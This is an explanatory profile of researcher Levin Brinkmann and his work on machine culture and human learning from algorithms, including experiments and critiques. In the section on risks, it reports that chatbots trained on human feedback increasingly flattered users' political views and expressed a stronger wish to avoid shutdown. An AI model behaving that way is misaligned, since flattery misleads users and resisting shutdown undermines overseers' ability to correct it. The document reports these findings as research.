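# Levin Brinkmann: career and research on machines in human culture

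## From physics and fashion to the Max Planck Institute

Levin Brinkmann is a research scientist at the Center for Humans and Machines, part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. He studies how people and intelligent machines learn from each other, and what happens to ideas from machines after people adopt them. He is known mainly for the concept of machine culture, or culture mediated or generated by machines, which he and 14 co-authors set out in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. He has also run experiments in which people could copy strategies that algorithms had found. He started in physics and worked for several years as a data scientist in fashion and advertising before moving into this research.

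### Education and posts

Brinkmann received a master's degree in physics from the University of Göttingen in 2014. He then went into industry, where he developed "inspirational algorithms for creative workers", according to an old staff page of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. One of his employers was Outfittery, an online styling service for men. According to his profile at metaLAB, a Harvard group that works between research and the arts, his interest in people and machines as makers of culture began with a job at a fashion start-up, where he built an AI assistant for professional stylists.

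The year he joined the Center is not on public record, but it was between September 2019, when he published as a member of Outfittery's staff, and 2022, when he published his first experiment on people learning from algorithms with the Center as his affiliation. He was a predoctoral fellow at the Center when Empirica, a platform for running group experiments online, interviewed him about that experiment.

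Brinkmann received a doctorate in natural sciences from the Technical University of Berlin in 2025. His thesis was titled *Artificial and Collective Intelligence in Hybrid Social Systems*, where "hybrid" means containing both people and algorithms. His entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates, is titled *Levin Urs Leonard Brinkmann*. It lists Iyad Rahwan, the Center's director, as his only advisor and classifies the thesis under computer science. The biography in the Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Levin Brinkmann* gives the field as computational social science, which uses computer models and large data sets to study social behavior. Both labels fit his work, in which he trains algorithms and tests them with human participants. The institute's press release of August 2026 calls him a research scientist, although the outdated staff page still lists him as a predoctoral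 fellow. He is also an affiliate of metaLAB.

### The Outfittery recommender

Outfittery employed hundreds of stylists, who put together thousands of outfits a day. Much of the difficulty lay in what the company called style fit, such as which shoes go with a particular shirt and trousers. *Supporting stylists by recommending fashion style* (Kuhn, Bourke and colleagues, 2019) described software that helped stylists choose. Earlier systems had mostly judged garments from photographs and written descriptions, but Outfittery's program learned only from which garments its stylists had packed together.

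Kuhn and colleagues adapted word2vec, a small neural network from language processing. It learns which words tend to occur together and gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that records its position relative to the others. The researchers treated each garment as a word and each outfit as a sentence. They had about 300,000 outfits, averaging six garments each, drawn from some 20,000 products. For every pair that a stylist had packed, such as trousers and shoes, the program also drew 80 random pairings of the same kind. Training raised the score of the real pair and lowered the scores of the random ones. The random garments had to come from the same period's stock. Otherwise, a winter coat and a summer shoe would have looked like a bad match because the warehouse never held both at once.

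Each garment received two vectors, one for its role as the item under consideration (u) and one for its role as part of the surroundings (v). The fit between garments A and B was the average of two similarities:

fit(A, B) = ½ [sim(u_A, v_B) + sim(u_B, v_A)]

Here "sim" is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when two vectors point the same way. Each garment has two positions because, if it had only one and fit meant closeness, garments that suited the same shirt would tend to suit each other. A white shirt goes with both a suit jacket and shorts, but the jacket does not go with the shorts.

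The program scored a garment by averaging how well it matched each piece already chosen for the outfit. Interviews with the stylists had suggested that an outfit might be treated as a sum of such pairs. Kuhn and colleagues also tried a more elaborate model that learned how much each pairing should count, reasoning that a belt depends more on the shoes than on the jacket. This model did slightly worse than the simple average.

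In the main comparison, a model had to pick the garment a stylist had actually used from four of the same type, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The averaging model scored 0.471 and the weighted one 0.442. An earlier model by Vasileva and colleagues, which works from images and text, scored 0.317 on Outfittery's data. Kuhn and colleagues rightly call the datasets and models "not fully comparable". The earlier model was trained on women's fashion and scored about 0.57 on its own data, so part of the gap reflects how poorly it carried over to menswear. Chance is a sounder baseline, and the averaging and weighted models beat it by using the stylists' past choices, without images, to pick the right garment nearly half the time.

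Hundreds of stylists used the software daily, and the outfits they packed with its help became new training data. The stylists' taste therefore fed into the model, and the model's rankings fed back to the stylists. Kuhn and colleagues saw the new data as a practical advantage. They noticed that a version that composed whole outfits by itself tended to prefer popular products, and they left open whether its outfits were varied enough. They did not test whether the stylists' own habits shifted, which is close to the question Brinkmann later studied in the laboratory. The paper does not show how much of the system was his. It lists the main contributor first and the other ten authors alphabetically, so his third place reflects his surname.

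### The Center and the study of cultural evolution

Rahwan founded and directs the Center for Humans and Machines, and is one of the directors of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. He was an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until June 2020, according to the institute's *Iyad Rahwan is among the top 100 minds in Berlin science 2023*. He is also an honorary professor at the Technical University of Berlin, which granted Brinkmann's degree.

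The Center studies how digital media and AI disrupt the ways people think, learn, work, play, cooperate and govern. The papers presented as canonical on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Humans and Machines* page include the Moral Machine experiment, on the trade-offs a self-driving car may have to make in an accident; a study of whether people behave less honestly when they delegate a task to AI; and the 2023 paper on machine culture. On his website, Human × Machine, Rahwan calls the general approach "science fiction science", in which researchers try to measure the social effects of a technology before it has spread, while there is still time to steer it.

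Brinkmann's part of this program is cultural evolution, the change over time in the ideas, skills and habits that people learn from one another. Three processes drive it. Variation produces new forms, as when a man baking his family's usual bread runs out of sugar and uses honey. Transmission passes a form from one person to another, as when a neighbor likes the loaf and asks how to make it. The neighbor's request is also an example of social learning, which is learning by observing or copying others instead of by one's own trial and error. In selection, people keep some forms and drop others. For example, some years later most of the street bakes with honey, while another household's experiment with raisins has died out.

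The bread example also shows why a single act of copying is weak evidence of cultural change. If the neighbor bakes with honey once and never again, the street's bread stays the same. "Human cultural evolution depends on knowledge being transmitted across many individuals and generations," Brinkmann said in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026). The Center's project on the subject studies how AI affects the innovation and transmission of ideas and behaviors, according to the institute's *Sample Project* page. Brinkmann's 2022 and 2026 experiments both tested whether a machine's solution lasts when passed along a line of human learners.

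He prefers to study such questions in controlled online experiments. In the Empirica interview he acknowledged that his group also works with data collected "in the wild", but he expected virtual laboratory experiments to remain the "gold standard" for research on people and AI. An experimenter can give everyone the same task and change only who or what came before them, whereas on the open internet, people who learn from an algorithm differ in many other ways from people who do not. The drawback is that the tasks are artificial and the societies last only about an hour.

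Brinkmann has presented this work to academic and public audiences. In September 2024 he gave a talk, *Machine culture*, at the Cultural Evolution Society's conference in Durham, England. He also gave a short main-stage talk on artistic style and generative AI at IC2S2, the main international conference on computational social science. Outside academia, according to metaLAB, he appeared on the Wikipedia stage at the conference of the Chaos Computer Club, the German hackers' association, and took part in a program on digital biology at Kühlhaus Berlin. The Silbersalz Festival lists him alongside *Preparations for a Miracle*, a 2024 science-fiction documentary by Tobias Nölle. *Spook the Machine*, his project on emotional encounters with AI, is both research and art.

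### Collaborators and papers on people among AI agents

Brinkmann's most frequent co-author is Rahwan, who is usually listed last, the position that tends to go to a project's senior researcher. Niccolò Pescetelli is listed last on the 2022 experiment by Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, including Thomas F. Müller. On the 2026 experiment, Brinkmann shares equal credit with Thomas F. Eisenmann and Anne-Marie Nussberger, and Maxime Derex is also a co-author. Hiromu Yakura led the study of chatbot vocabulary in human speech, on which Brinkmann is third of six authors. Brinkmann tends to lead the work on cultural transmission and to support colleagues on related subjects. His output has also grown. An online bibliography under his name lists 11 papers from 2019 to 2025, six of them from 2025, though it omits at least the 2022 experiment.

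Three of these papers concern power, trust and pay more than culture. Brinkmann is first author of the earliest, which addresses the fear that AI able to predict human behavior will favor governments and large companies over everyone else. Protest movements often have no central leadership, and in *Adversarial Dynamics in Centralized Versus Decentralized Intelligent Systems*, Brinkmann, Cebrian and Pescetelli (2023) studied how such a network fares against a central opponent that tries to predict it. They modeled the contest as a coordination game and used Q-learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. Under some conditions, the rivalry pushed both sides into more complex behavior as each tried to outdo the other. When the decentralized agents shared a predictive algorithm of their own, they began to align their actions. Brinkmann and colleagues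 take this as evidence that loosely organized people can overcome the danger by coordinating in ever more complex ways, but a game played by simple programs is limited support for that claim. The model describes one way a network could withstand a central opponent, but doesn't establish how often real movements, which face fear, informers and unequal resources, would manage it.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, July 2025), a manuscript on which Brinkmann is second of six authors, studies trust among human participants in an investment game. The same six described the game in a conference paper that year, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points and could keep them or invest them in one of two candidates. The chosen candidate got triple the amount,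 30 points, and had already decided how many to hand back. Before choosing, the selector could send each candidate a question and read the replies. In the mixed groups, five of the ten candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model.

In the first study, the bots returned 19 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned about 11, barely more than a selector would have had by keeping the money. The bots were also recognizable by their messages, which were two and a half times as long as the human ones. Yet selectors who did not know that bots were present chose people and bots about equally often. Once Jiang and colleagues took into account what selectors expected to get back, they found no sign of prejudice against bots. Instead, selectors misjudged the returns. They underestimated the bots throughout, and by the last round they overestimated the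 human candidates by about four points, as if they expected people to be as generous as the bots. In a second study, an icon showed who was a bot. Selectors at first avoided the labeled bots, but they learned from the results and came to choose them more often than the human candidates. Whether this holds outside the game depends on how the bots behave. The bots in these studies had no instructions about strategy and could not learn from one round to the next. A company's sales agent might write equally long and friendly messages but return much less.

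In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that being managed by a machine worked to people's disadvantage. Brinkmann is second of the paper's seven authors. The team built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft and recruited 382 experienced players as workers. Each had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. Some workers had a human manager who was also a skilled player. Others had an AI manager that applied rules about how quickly the worker progressed toward the pickaxe.

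Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while the rule-based AI paid 18, about 40 percent less. The AI rated almost everyone intermediate and gave the top grade in 1 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent for the human managers. But its workers did not rate their treatment as less fair overall, and Dong and colleagues found no credible drop in their motivation. Workers under a human manager felt that a rating below their own estimate was unfair and one above it was fair. This reaction was much weaker under the rule-based AI, but it returned when a human manager delivered the ratings after seeing the AI's recommendation. This suggests that workers responded to who judged them as well as to the rating. Dong and colleagues warn of "silent exploitation", in which people may accept lower pay from an apparently impartial machine that they would resent from a boss.

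The effect did not hold under another AI manager, a decision-tree model trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos. It cut wages by 60 percent, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell. This manager was harsher and also judged by a different logic, so it is unclear from the experiment which difference provoked the reaction. The finding that motivation did not fall under the rule-based manager is also uncertain. The estimated effect was a small decline of 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05, so a loss similar to the 0.14 decline under the decision-tree manager remains possible. The workers were mostly young men, and they worked for about 40 minutes without being able to talk to one another, whereas a real workforce has months to compare pay.

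## The concept of machine culture

The concept of machine culture concerns what people learn from machines and pass on to others, while the experiments on trust and pay record how people behave when dealing with a machine. *Machine culture*, the Perspective article that introduced the concept in November 2023, argues for a view using existing research and reports no new experiment.

Six of the authors worked at the Center for Humans and Machines: Brinkmann, Fabian Baumann, Thomas F. Müller, Anne-Marie Nussberger, Agnieszka Czaplicka and Rahwan. Jean-François Bonnefon and Maxime Derex were at the Toulouse School of Economics. Alberto Acerbi came from sociology, Thomas L. Griffiths from psychology and computer science, Joseph Henrich from human evolutionary biology, and Richard McElreath from evolutionary anthropology. The other three came from AI research: Joel Z. Leibo of DeepMind, Pierre-Yves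 Oudeyer of the French institute Inria, and Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence.

Brinkmann is the paper's first author. He and Rahwan conceived it and are its corresponding authors. According to a note, seven authors prepared the manuscript and share equal credit: Brinkmann, Baumann, Bonnefon, Derex, Müller, Nussberger and Rahwan. The other eight reviewed it and commented. The paper's particular claims are therefore the work of a group.

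### The argument

"Machine culture" defines culture as "information capable of affecting individuals' behaviours" that individuals acquire from others through social transmission. Culture changes through variation, transmission and selection, and a large shift in any of the three can redirect it. The paper's example is Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder from China added something new to warfare (variation), Gutenberg's press changed how ideas spread (transmission), and the Renaissance revived a taste for Classical ideals (selection).

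Brinkmann and his co-authors argue that intelligent machines now alter all three processes of cultural evolution (variation, transmission and selection) at once, and that simultaneous changes have fast and large effects. They conclude that human culture is turning into machine culture, "culture mediated or generated by machines". They trace the start of this change to the early days of the internet, when search engines and social media feeds began to rank what people saw. The evidence is stronger for the separate effects than for the combined one. They call their table of possible effects "tentative conjectures" and admit that nobody yet knows how to measure the share of cultural change that comes from algorithms.

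They base their claim about variation on how little one person can try out in a lifetime. People therefore rely on solutions that earlier generations worked out, and their inventions tend to stay close to what their culture already contains. A program that learns by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, can do without those solutions. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game broke with the custom of securing territory along the edge of the board early on. AlphaGo estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making that move. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, rediscovered human strategies and found better ones.

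The quality of human professionals' decisions, as judged by a stronger program, had barely improved since 1950 but rose suddenly after the match. Some of the new human moves resembled neither older human play nor AlphaGo's, so the machine's discoveries seem to have led people to invent more of their own.

On transmission, "Machine culture" compares a chatbot to both a book and a teacher, since it stores knowledge and can also explain it. The paper calls chatbots "cultural models", meaning sources that people learn from and copy. Its main example is ChatGPT, which students ask to do their homework and programmers use to write code. Information tends to get lost as people pass it on, and spoken teaching preserves more of it than observation alone. Machine teachers might therefore slow the loss, and people have already used language models to help revive languages close to extinction. But these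 models perform poorly in languages with little training text, and a chatbot asked to polish a text in such a language may remove some of its local character.

The paper also argues that people compress what they know into rules, such as scientific theories, because nobody can learn or teach a mass of raw data, but that machines can process the data directly. It gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists might focus on collecting more measured structures for future versions of AlphaFold and spend less effort on refining theories of how atoms interact. The paper adds that theories may still matter for human understanding.

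Recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shop, streaming service or social network shows its users, mainly affect selection. If two customers have bought the same films and music, the system may show one of them a book that the other liked, even if it has nothing obvious in common with the films. Recommenders also change whom people learn from. For example, the "who to follow" feature on X, formerly Twitter, disproportionately benefited users who were already the most popular. Companies usually tune these systems to hold attention, which can favor emotional and moralizing content, and creators respond by making more of it. People also select among machines, for example when they pick a chatbot because it is cheaper or more helpful than another.

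### Where the boundary lies

The paper's glossary restricts "machines" to intelligent ones, so a printing press does not count as machine culture. The paper treats Gutenberg's press as an earlier shift in transmission. But the definition is vague about simple software. It requires only that a machine "may possess" abilities such as planning and adapting, and the paper's examples of selection by machines include ranking by popularity, which a program or a clerk can do by counting sales.

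Human work ranked by a recommender plainly counts as machine culture, because the machine influences which items spread. A human idea repeated by a chatbot also counts. For example, Brinkmann and his 14 co-authors had OpenAI's GPT-4 summarize their manuscript and then write the paper's conclusion, which they printed with minimal editing. The paper sets no minimum for the machine's share, so if a program had only corrected two commas in a conclusion that Brinkmann wrote himself, it would be hard to say whether a machine had mediated the text.

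Move 37 is the clearest case of culture generated by a machine. Under the paper's definition, the move would have been a discovery but not yet a cultural trait if no other players had seen it. The new moves that people developed afterward are harder to classify, because no machine had played them but the players might not have found them without AlphaGo.

### Objections

One objection is that "mediated or generated" covers too much. Most news, music and writing online passes through some ranking or editing software, so the term could apply to nearly all of it. Tools have also shaped culture since it began, and "Machine culture" gives this as a reason why a baseline is hard to find.

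*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, offers a reply. It argues that earlier technologies only mediated culture, and people remained indispensable for copying and spreading it, whereas AI could gradually replace human thinking in every role it plays in culture. This is a good reason to separate AI from the printing press, but it supports the word "generated" in the definition of machine culture better than the word "mediated", because a program that ranks human songs for human listeners still depends on people to write the songs and listen to them.

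The case for a single broad term is that the technologies are merging. A chatbot can both produce an idea and recommend how to refine it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI may increasingly mediate creation, transmission and selection together as people come to depend on it. Even so, someone measuring machine culture would learn more by counting what machines rank separately from what they make.

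Other critics doubt that machines add anything of their own. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use and reorganize information that others have accumulated. In their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine. They argue that people come up with new beliefs and values, and the technology transmits and organizes them. They also expect large models to be least accurate in situations that are new or were rare in the training data.

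*Machine culture* concedes part of this. It says that language models "primarily learn to reproduce human cultural output", and that image generators may be limited to the concepts in their training data, but it argues that much human creativity is recombination too. One of its examples is an avocado-shaped armchair that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E drew on request. Go provides a stronger answer, because AlphaGo Zero had no human games to recombine. Farrell and colleagues' argument concerns models trained on human work, so it does not cover AlphaGo Zero.

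A sentence can be new even if its meaning is borrowed from human text. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) show this in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* with an imaginary program that randomly replaces the names in a sentence. Given a line about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written that, but its names and grammar come from human text. Lederman and Mahowald use such cases to defend the view that language models resemble libraries or printing presses, and then raise a problem for it. Models can make up a name for something they have just invented, and that name cannot have borrowed its reference from the training text. It would be simpler to suppose that the models have limited beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald count this as evidence that they do, for anyone who takes seriously the theory that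 a system has beliefs if supposing so explains its behavior well.

Under the concept of machine culture, a new variant produced by a machine matters to cultural evolution once others learn it and act on it, whether or not the machine meant anything by it.

The 2023 paper left open whether generative AI can get beyond human culture. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further, using the same three processes but describing generative AI systems as "independent sources of innovation". In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) cite the 2023 paper and Farrell and colleagues together for the view that AI is better understood as a distinct cultural and social technology with its own dynamics than as a humanlike mind. James Evans also co-wrote the article with Farrell that compared AI to print and markets,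 so at least one person who made that comparison finds the two positions compatible.

### Other meanings of the term

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), Hu, Peng and colleagues cite the 2023 paper but use "Machine Culture" to mean regularities in what language models produce. They gave eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology to American models (GPT-4o, with DALL-E 3 for images) and Chinese ones (ERNIE 4.5 and iRAG-1.0). They ran each task 100 times for every combination of model origin and prompt language (English or Chinese).

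In one task, the models chose which two of three things go together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. East Asian participants tend to pair the seagull with the sky, where it flies, and Americans tend to pair it with the dog, another animal. The models showed the opposite pattern, with the American model scoring 8.10 on the preference for pairing by relationship and the Chinese model scoring 6.04. The language of the prompt made no significant difference. In another task, the models rated how often a person would ideally have various feelings. Prompted in English, the Chinese model gave calm, pleasant feelings the top score in all 100 runs.

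Hu and colleagues conclude that the models neither reflect their developers' culture nor switch cultures with the language of the prompt, as bilingual people can. However, when the models explained why an employee kept arriving late, Chinese prompts moved the answers slightly toward collective causes, as research on people would predict. The study also covered only one developer per country, OpenAI and Baidu, so differences between their models could come from company practices rather than national origin. Hu and colleagues attribute the uniform top scores to training with human feedback, but they did not compare models with and without it.

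These regularities would exist even if nobody read the output. In the 2023 paper's sense of the term, they are raw material that becomes culture when someone picks it up. Measuring them is one item on that paper's research agenda, so Hu and colleagues in effect use "machine culture" to name one part of the subject.

*From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (Bülbül, 2026) extends the idea to patterns that AI agents form among themselves. It draws on a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which groups of language-model agents settled on shared names through repeated interaction and developed collective biases that no single agent had at the start. The names did spread, but only between machines. The phrase "generated by machines" could cover this, although the main examples in the 2023 paper all involve people who use or learn from what a machine provides.

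### Risks and the research agenda

The 2023 paper describes two opposite dangers to cultural diversity. A few dominant models could make culture more uniform, especially if new models learn from text that older ones wrote. Repeating this training can narrow a model's output to very few traits, which researchers call model collapse. Personalized models could instead confirm each user's opinions until people no longer share a view of the world, a "Tower of Babel" scenario. Brinkmann and his coauthors do not say which is more likely or how much diversity would be healthy.

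Brinkmann and colleagues treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, partly as a matter of selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more common. This can make a chatbot more helpful and honest, but people may prefer an appealing story to a true one. The paper cites chatbots that increasingly endorsed inflated political views or expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown.

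The paper briefly discusses governance, including votes on rival algorithms, language models that draft statements a divided group can agree on, and "society-in-the-loop" control, in which society as a whole oversees the machines. Developers can try to build a community's values into a model through the choice of training data, human feedback or written rules. The paper also calls for ways to check which values a model has actually learned.

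*Machine culture* also names superhuman AI as a possible threat to human existence, but notes that experts disagree about the degree and timing of the risk. It proposes treating companies, universities and states, together with the machines they use, as competing units in cultural evolution, and engineering that process so that humans survive and keep their agency. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* page likewise expects competition among "superminds", groups of people and AI systems, to shape future progress. Neither text explains how to make such competition serve people, and the competition might equally reward the organization that hands the most decisions to machines. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which cites the 2023 paper, warns that a shift to AI-mediated culture could weaken the feedback that has historically kept culture in line with human interests.

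Much of the research agenda is about measurement. Research on "filter bubbles" first treated algorithms as the decisive influence on what people see online, and later gave more weight to users' own choices. "Machine Culture" proposes separating such causes and tracing how machine-made art, writing and music affect what people make. Another question on the agenda is whether people and machines will end up helping each other or in an evolutionary arms race. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that forecasts of where a culture is heading have become worse, even as descriptions of it have become more precise, because the models researchers use to describe a culture now also affect it. Brinkmann's laboratory experiments, the first of which appeared a year before the paper, avoid part of this problem.

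## Whether people learn and keep what machines discover

Go shows that people can learn from machines, but not whether they would keep what they learned if the machines were gone. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of human players' moves that match the machine's has risen steeply since 2017, when a strong program became publicly available. But professionals train with such programs daily, so they can relearn anything they forget. In two of Brinkmann's transmission experiments, the machine appears only near the start, and later participants can learn only from other people. The machine's help soon wore off in the first experiment but often lasted to the end in the second.

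### The 2022 experiment

Participants moved through a network of six points joined by arrows. Two arrows led out of each point, and each arrow was worth −100, −20, 20 or 140 points. Participants had 15 seconds to enter an eight-move path with the highest total they could find. The whole network was visible, so they could in principle have compared all 256 possible paths.

People simplify such problems by giving up on a route once it starts with a large loss. Quentin Huys and colleagues had described this habit in 2012, using a similar task, and Brinkmann and his co-authors call it aversive pruning. In the model they took over from Huys's team, a move is worth its immediate reward plus a discounted share of whatever the best next moves will bring:

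value of a move = reward now + (1 − γ) × value of the best next move

The discount γ, the share by which players reduce the value of what comes next, is larger after a big loss. In a pilot study for the 2022 experiment, it was about 0.20 normally and 0.45 after a loss of 100.

An invented example with three moves shows how this leads to a short-sighted choice. A safe route gives 20 points three times, totalling 60. Another route loses 100 and then gives 140 twice, totalling 180. With the pilot values, the safe route seems worth 20 + 0.8 × (20 + 0.8 × 20) = 48.8 points, and the other route seems worth −100 + 0.55 × (140 + 0.8 × 140) = 38.6. A player would therefore tend to take the safe route and end up 120 points worse off. Without the extra discount after the loss, the other route would have seemed worth 101.6 points.

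Brinkmann and his co-authors gave their algorithm the opposite bias. It discounted the future heavily in general (γ = 0.5) but hardly at all after a large loss (γ = 0.05). In the invented example, it would favor the route with the large loss by 99.5 to 35. They tuned it to score about as well as a person overall, because they wanted to test a different way of choosing rather than a superhuman one. If its own path scored lower than its predecessor's, it copied the predecessor.

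The team created 800 networks and ran two chains of eight players on each. One chain was all human, and in the other the algorithm was the second player. Avoiding large losses improved the score in half of the networks but not in the other half. Each player watched a 15-second animation of the previous player's path, saw its score and then entered a path through the same network. Players did not know whether the previous player was a person or a program. The 177 participants played up to 80 rounds each, always on a new network, and switched between the two kinds of chain, so a "generation" was a position in a chain rather than a fixed group of people.

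On networks where avoiding losses lowered scores, the person directly after the algorithm scored 30.8 points more than Brinkmann and colleagues would have expected without it. All-human chains on these networks improved by about 3.9 points per generation, so this gain equaled about eight generations of human improvement. The next person gained about 13 points, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. After that the benefit disappeared, although the team had predicted in advance that it would last.

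It faded partly because people copied the algorithm less faithfully. For paths with equal scores, participants repeated about 17 percent fewer moves from the algorithm than from other people. They did not know which paths came from the algorithm, so prejudice against machines could not explain the difference. In all-human chains, too, players copied less from paths that contained large losses. Avoiding large losses kept people from finding the better paths and also made them drop those paths when they saw them.

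Vice's headline, *AI Inventing Its Own Culture, Passing It On to Humans, Sociologists Find*, went well beyond this, although the article reported that the improvement was short-lived. Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that there was "limited influence of bots on human cultural evolution". In their computer model, a chain that included an algorithm only once always drifted back to the all-human level, even if its members judged paths by score alone. Bias among the members only sped up the decline. The gain could last if algorithms appeared repeatedly along the chain, which is closer to a Go professional's situation.

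### The 2026 experiment

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development said the project's next problem was the persistence of machine-made ideas. In a June 2025 preprint, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues proposed three conditions for machine discoveries to have a lasting effect. *Nature Communications* published the study in August 2026 as *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*.

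The three conditions correspond to variation, transmission and selection. First, the strategy must be hard for people to find, or the machine adds nothing. Second, people must be able to learn it and pass it on. Third, it must be visibly better than what they already do. In the team's view, AlphaFold does not meet the second condition, because its superhuman predictions of protein shapes have not yet given scientists new intuitions. Chess comes closer to meeting it, since grandmasters have applied ideas extracted from an AI system after seeing only a few examples.

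In the new task, players again collected rewards by moving through a network. It had 12 positions and 30 links, and each player had ten moves. Each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. The players did not know that the network had four levels. On the lowest, a player could go back and forth for 200 points a move and collect at most 2,000. The 400-point links were on the highest level, and a player had to lose 50 points at least three times to get there. A player who took those losses in the first three moves and then collected 400 points seven times would finish with 2,650. Players saw only the links leading out of the positions they had visited, so they could not find the largest reward and work backward from it.

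The AI agents learned through deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the total reward that each move will lead to. Training repeatedly adjusted the estimate toward the reward just received plus 99 percent of the best estimate for the next position. Like the participants, the agents saw only the links ahead of them, and they did not plan explicitly. They had the advantage of speed, practicing on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while a person got through six. They also found the short-sighted strategy first and discovered the better one only with more training.

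The experiment had 1,155 human participants in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In the 15 hybrid groups, AI agents filled three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that. From the second generation on, each participant first practiced on two networks. They then saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some of these players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player solve a network, repeated the moves with corrections, and then tried the same network alone. After four networks, they solved four new ones as a demonstration for the next generation. Part of their bonus depended on how well the players who learned from them did.

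No participant met the same network twice, so they had to work out the general strategy of accepting losses early rather than copy a path. Of the 600 people in all-human groups, one discovered it unaided, and four others learned it from that player. In the hybrid groups, 90 percent of the first learners chose to learn from an AI agent. At least one person in that generation mastered the strategy in each of the 15 groups, and in nine groups it lasted to the end.

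Many participants could also explain the strategy. After learning from someone else, about 40 percent of those in hybrid groups described taking losses on purpose, compared with 2 percent in all-human groups. "Take a loss for the first three moves," one wrote. A short-sighted player wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense". The researchers did not pass these written explanations on, so each new generation had to infer the rule from the moves.

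### Why the outcomes differed

The second experiment changed several things at once. Participants in 2022 saw only one predecessor's score, while those in 2026 could compare five players and choose the best. Brinkmann isolated the effect of this choice in a simulation. Its agents could use a random, short-sighted or optimal strategy, which earned 600, 1,400 and 2,200 points on average, respectively. Machine agents discovered strategies at 1,000 times the human rate. Agents that copied the best of five predecessors could keep a machine's discovery that people would hardly ever have made, if it was not too difficult to pass on. The discovery almost always disappeared when agents copied a predecessor at random.

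The groups also gave the strategy more than one chance to be passed on. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to learn it succeeds 60 percent of the time. In a line of four people, each learning from the one before, the strategy survives about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). If eight people each learn from someone who knows it, the chance that all of them fail is less than one in a thousand (0.4⁸). Real groups do worse than this because some members choose the wrong person to learn from, but the strategy can still survive when one person fails to learn it.

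Participants also had more time to learn a simpler strategy. The team needed ten rounds of pilot studies to find a task that people could learn but not solve alone. In the first pilot, participants could not repeat the winning strategy even after seeing it. In the second, only four out of ten managed it with written instructions. Most people learned the strategy in a simpler version of the task, but then some found it without help. The team hid the unexplored parts of the network and later reduced the strategy to taking a loss whenever one was available. None of 51 people in a further pilot discovered it, and in the last pilot nine out of 20 imitated it without error.

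Finally, the machine in 2026 was clearly better than its human competitors, whereas the team had tuned the 2022 algorithm to match human performance. Together, these changes convincingly explain the different outcomes. People in 2022 could learn from the algorithm, as the next player's gain shows, but the improvement was modest, players had little time to understand it, and one player who copied poorly could lose it. The simulation is evidence that choosing whom to copy matters, and the pilots are evidence that learnability does. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time with human participants, so their relative importance is still unknown.

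### How much of the discovery lasted

The count of nine groups out of 15 uses a generous measure. Brinkmann and colleagues counted a generation as having the strategy if its best human player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one skilled player among eight was enough. Average scores across participants were about 405 points higher in hybrid groups than in all-human groups in the first generation of learners, and 229 points higher in the last. The gap narrowed mostly because the all-human groups improved by about 104 points, though the hybrid groups also declined by about 72.

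In the other six hybrid groups, nobody reached the 2,000-point mark in the final generation. Yet a chain of copying linked every participant in that generation, in all 15 groups, to an AI agent. The chain shows whom people chose to copy, but the strategy could still be lost along the way.

Five generations may also be too few to call the change permanent. According to the 2022 paper, a chain will eventually return to its usual level if each step carries some risk of loss. The same reasoning applies to an isolated group of eight in which hardly anyone would rediscover the strategy. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that larger populations should keep the strategy longer because they have more skilled learners to preserve it while others catch up.

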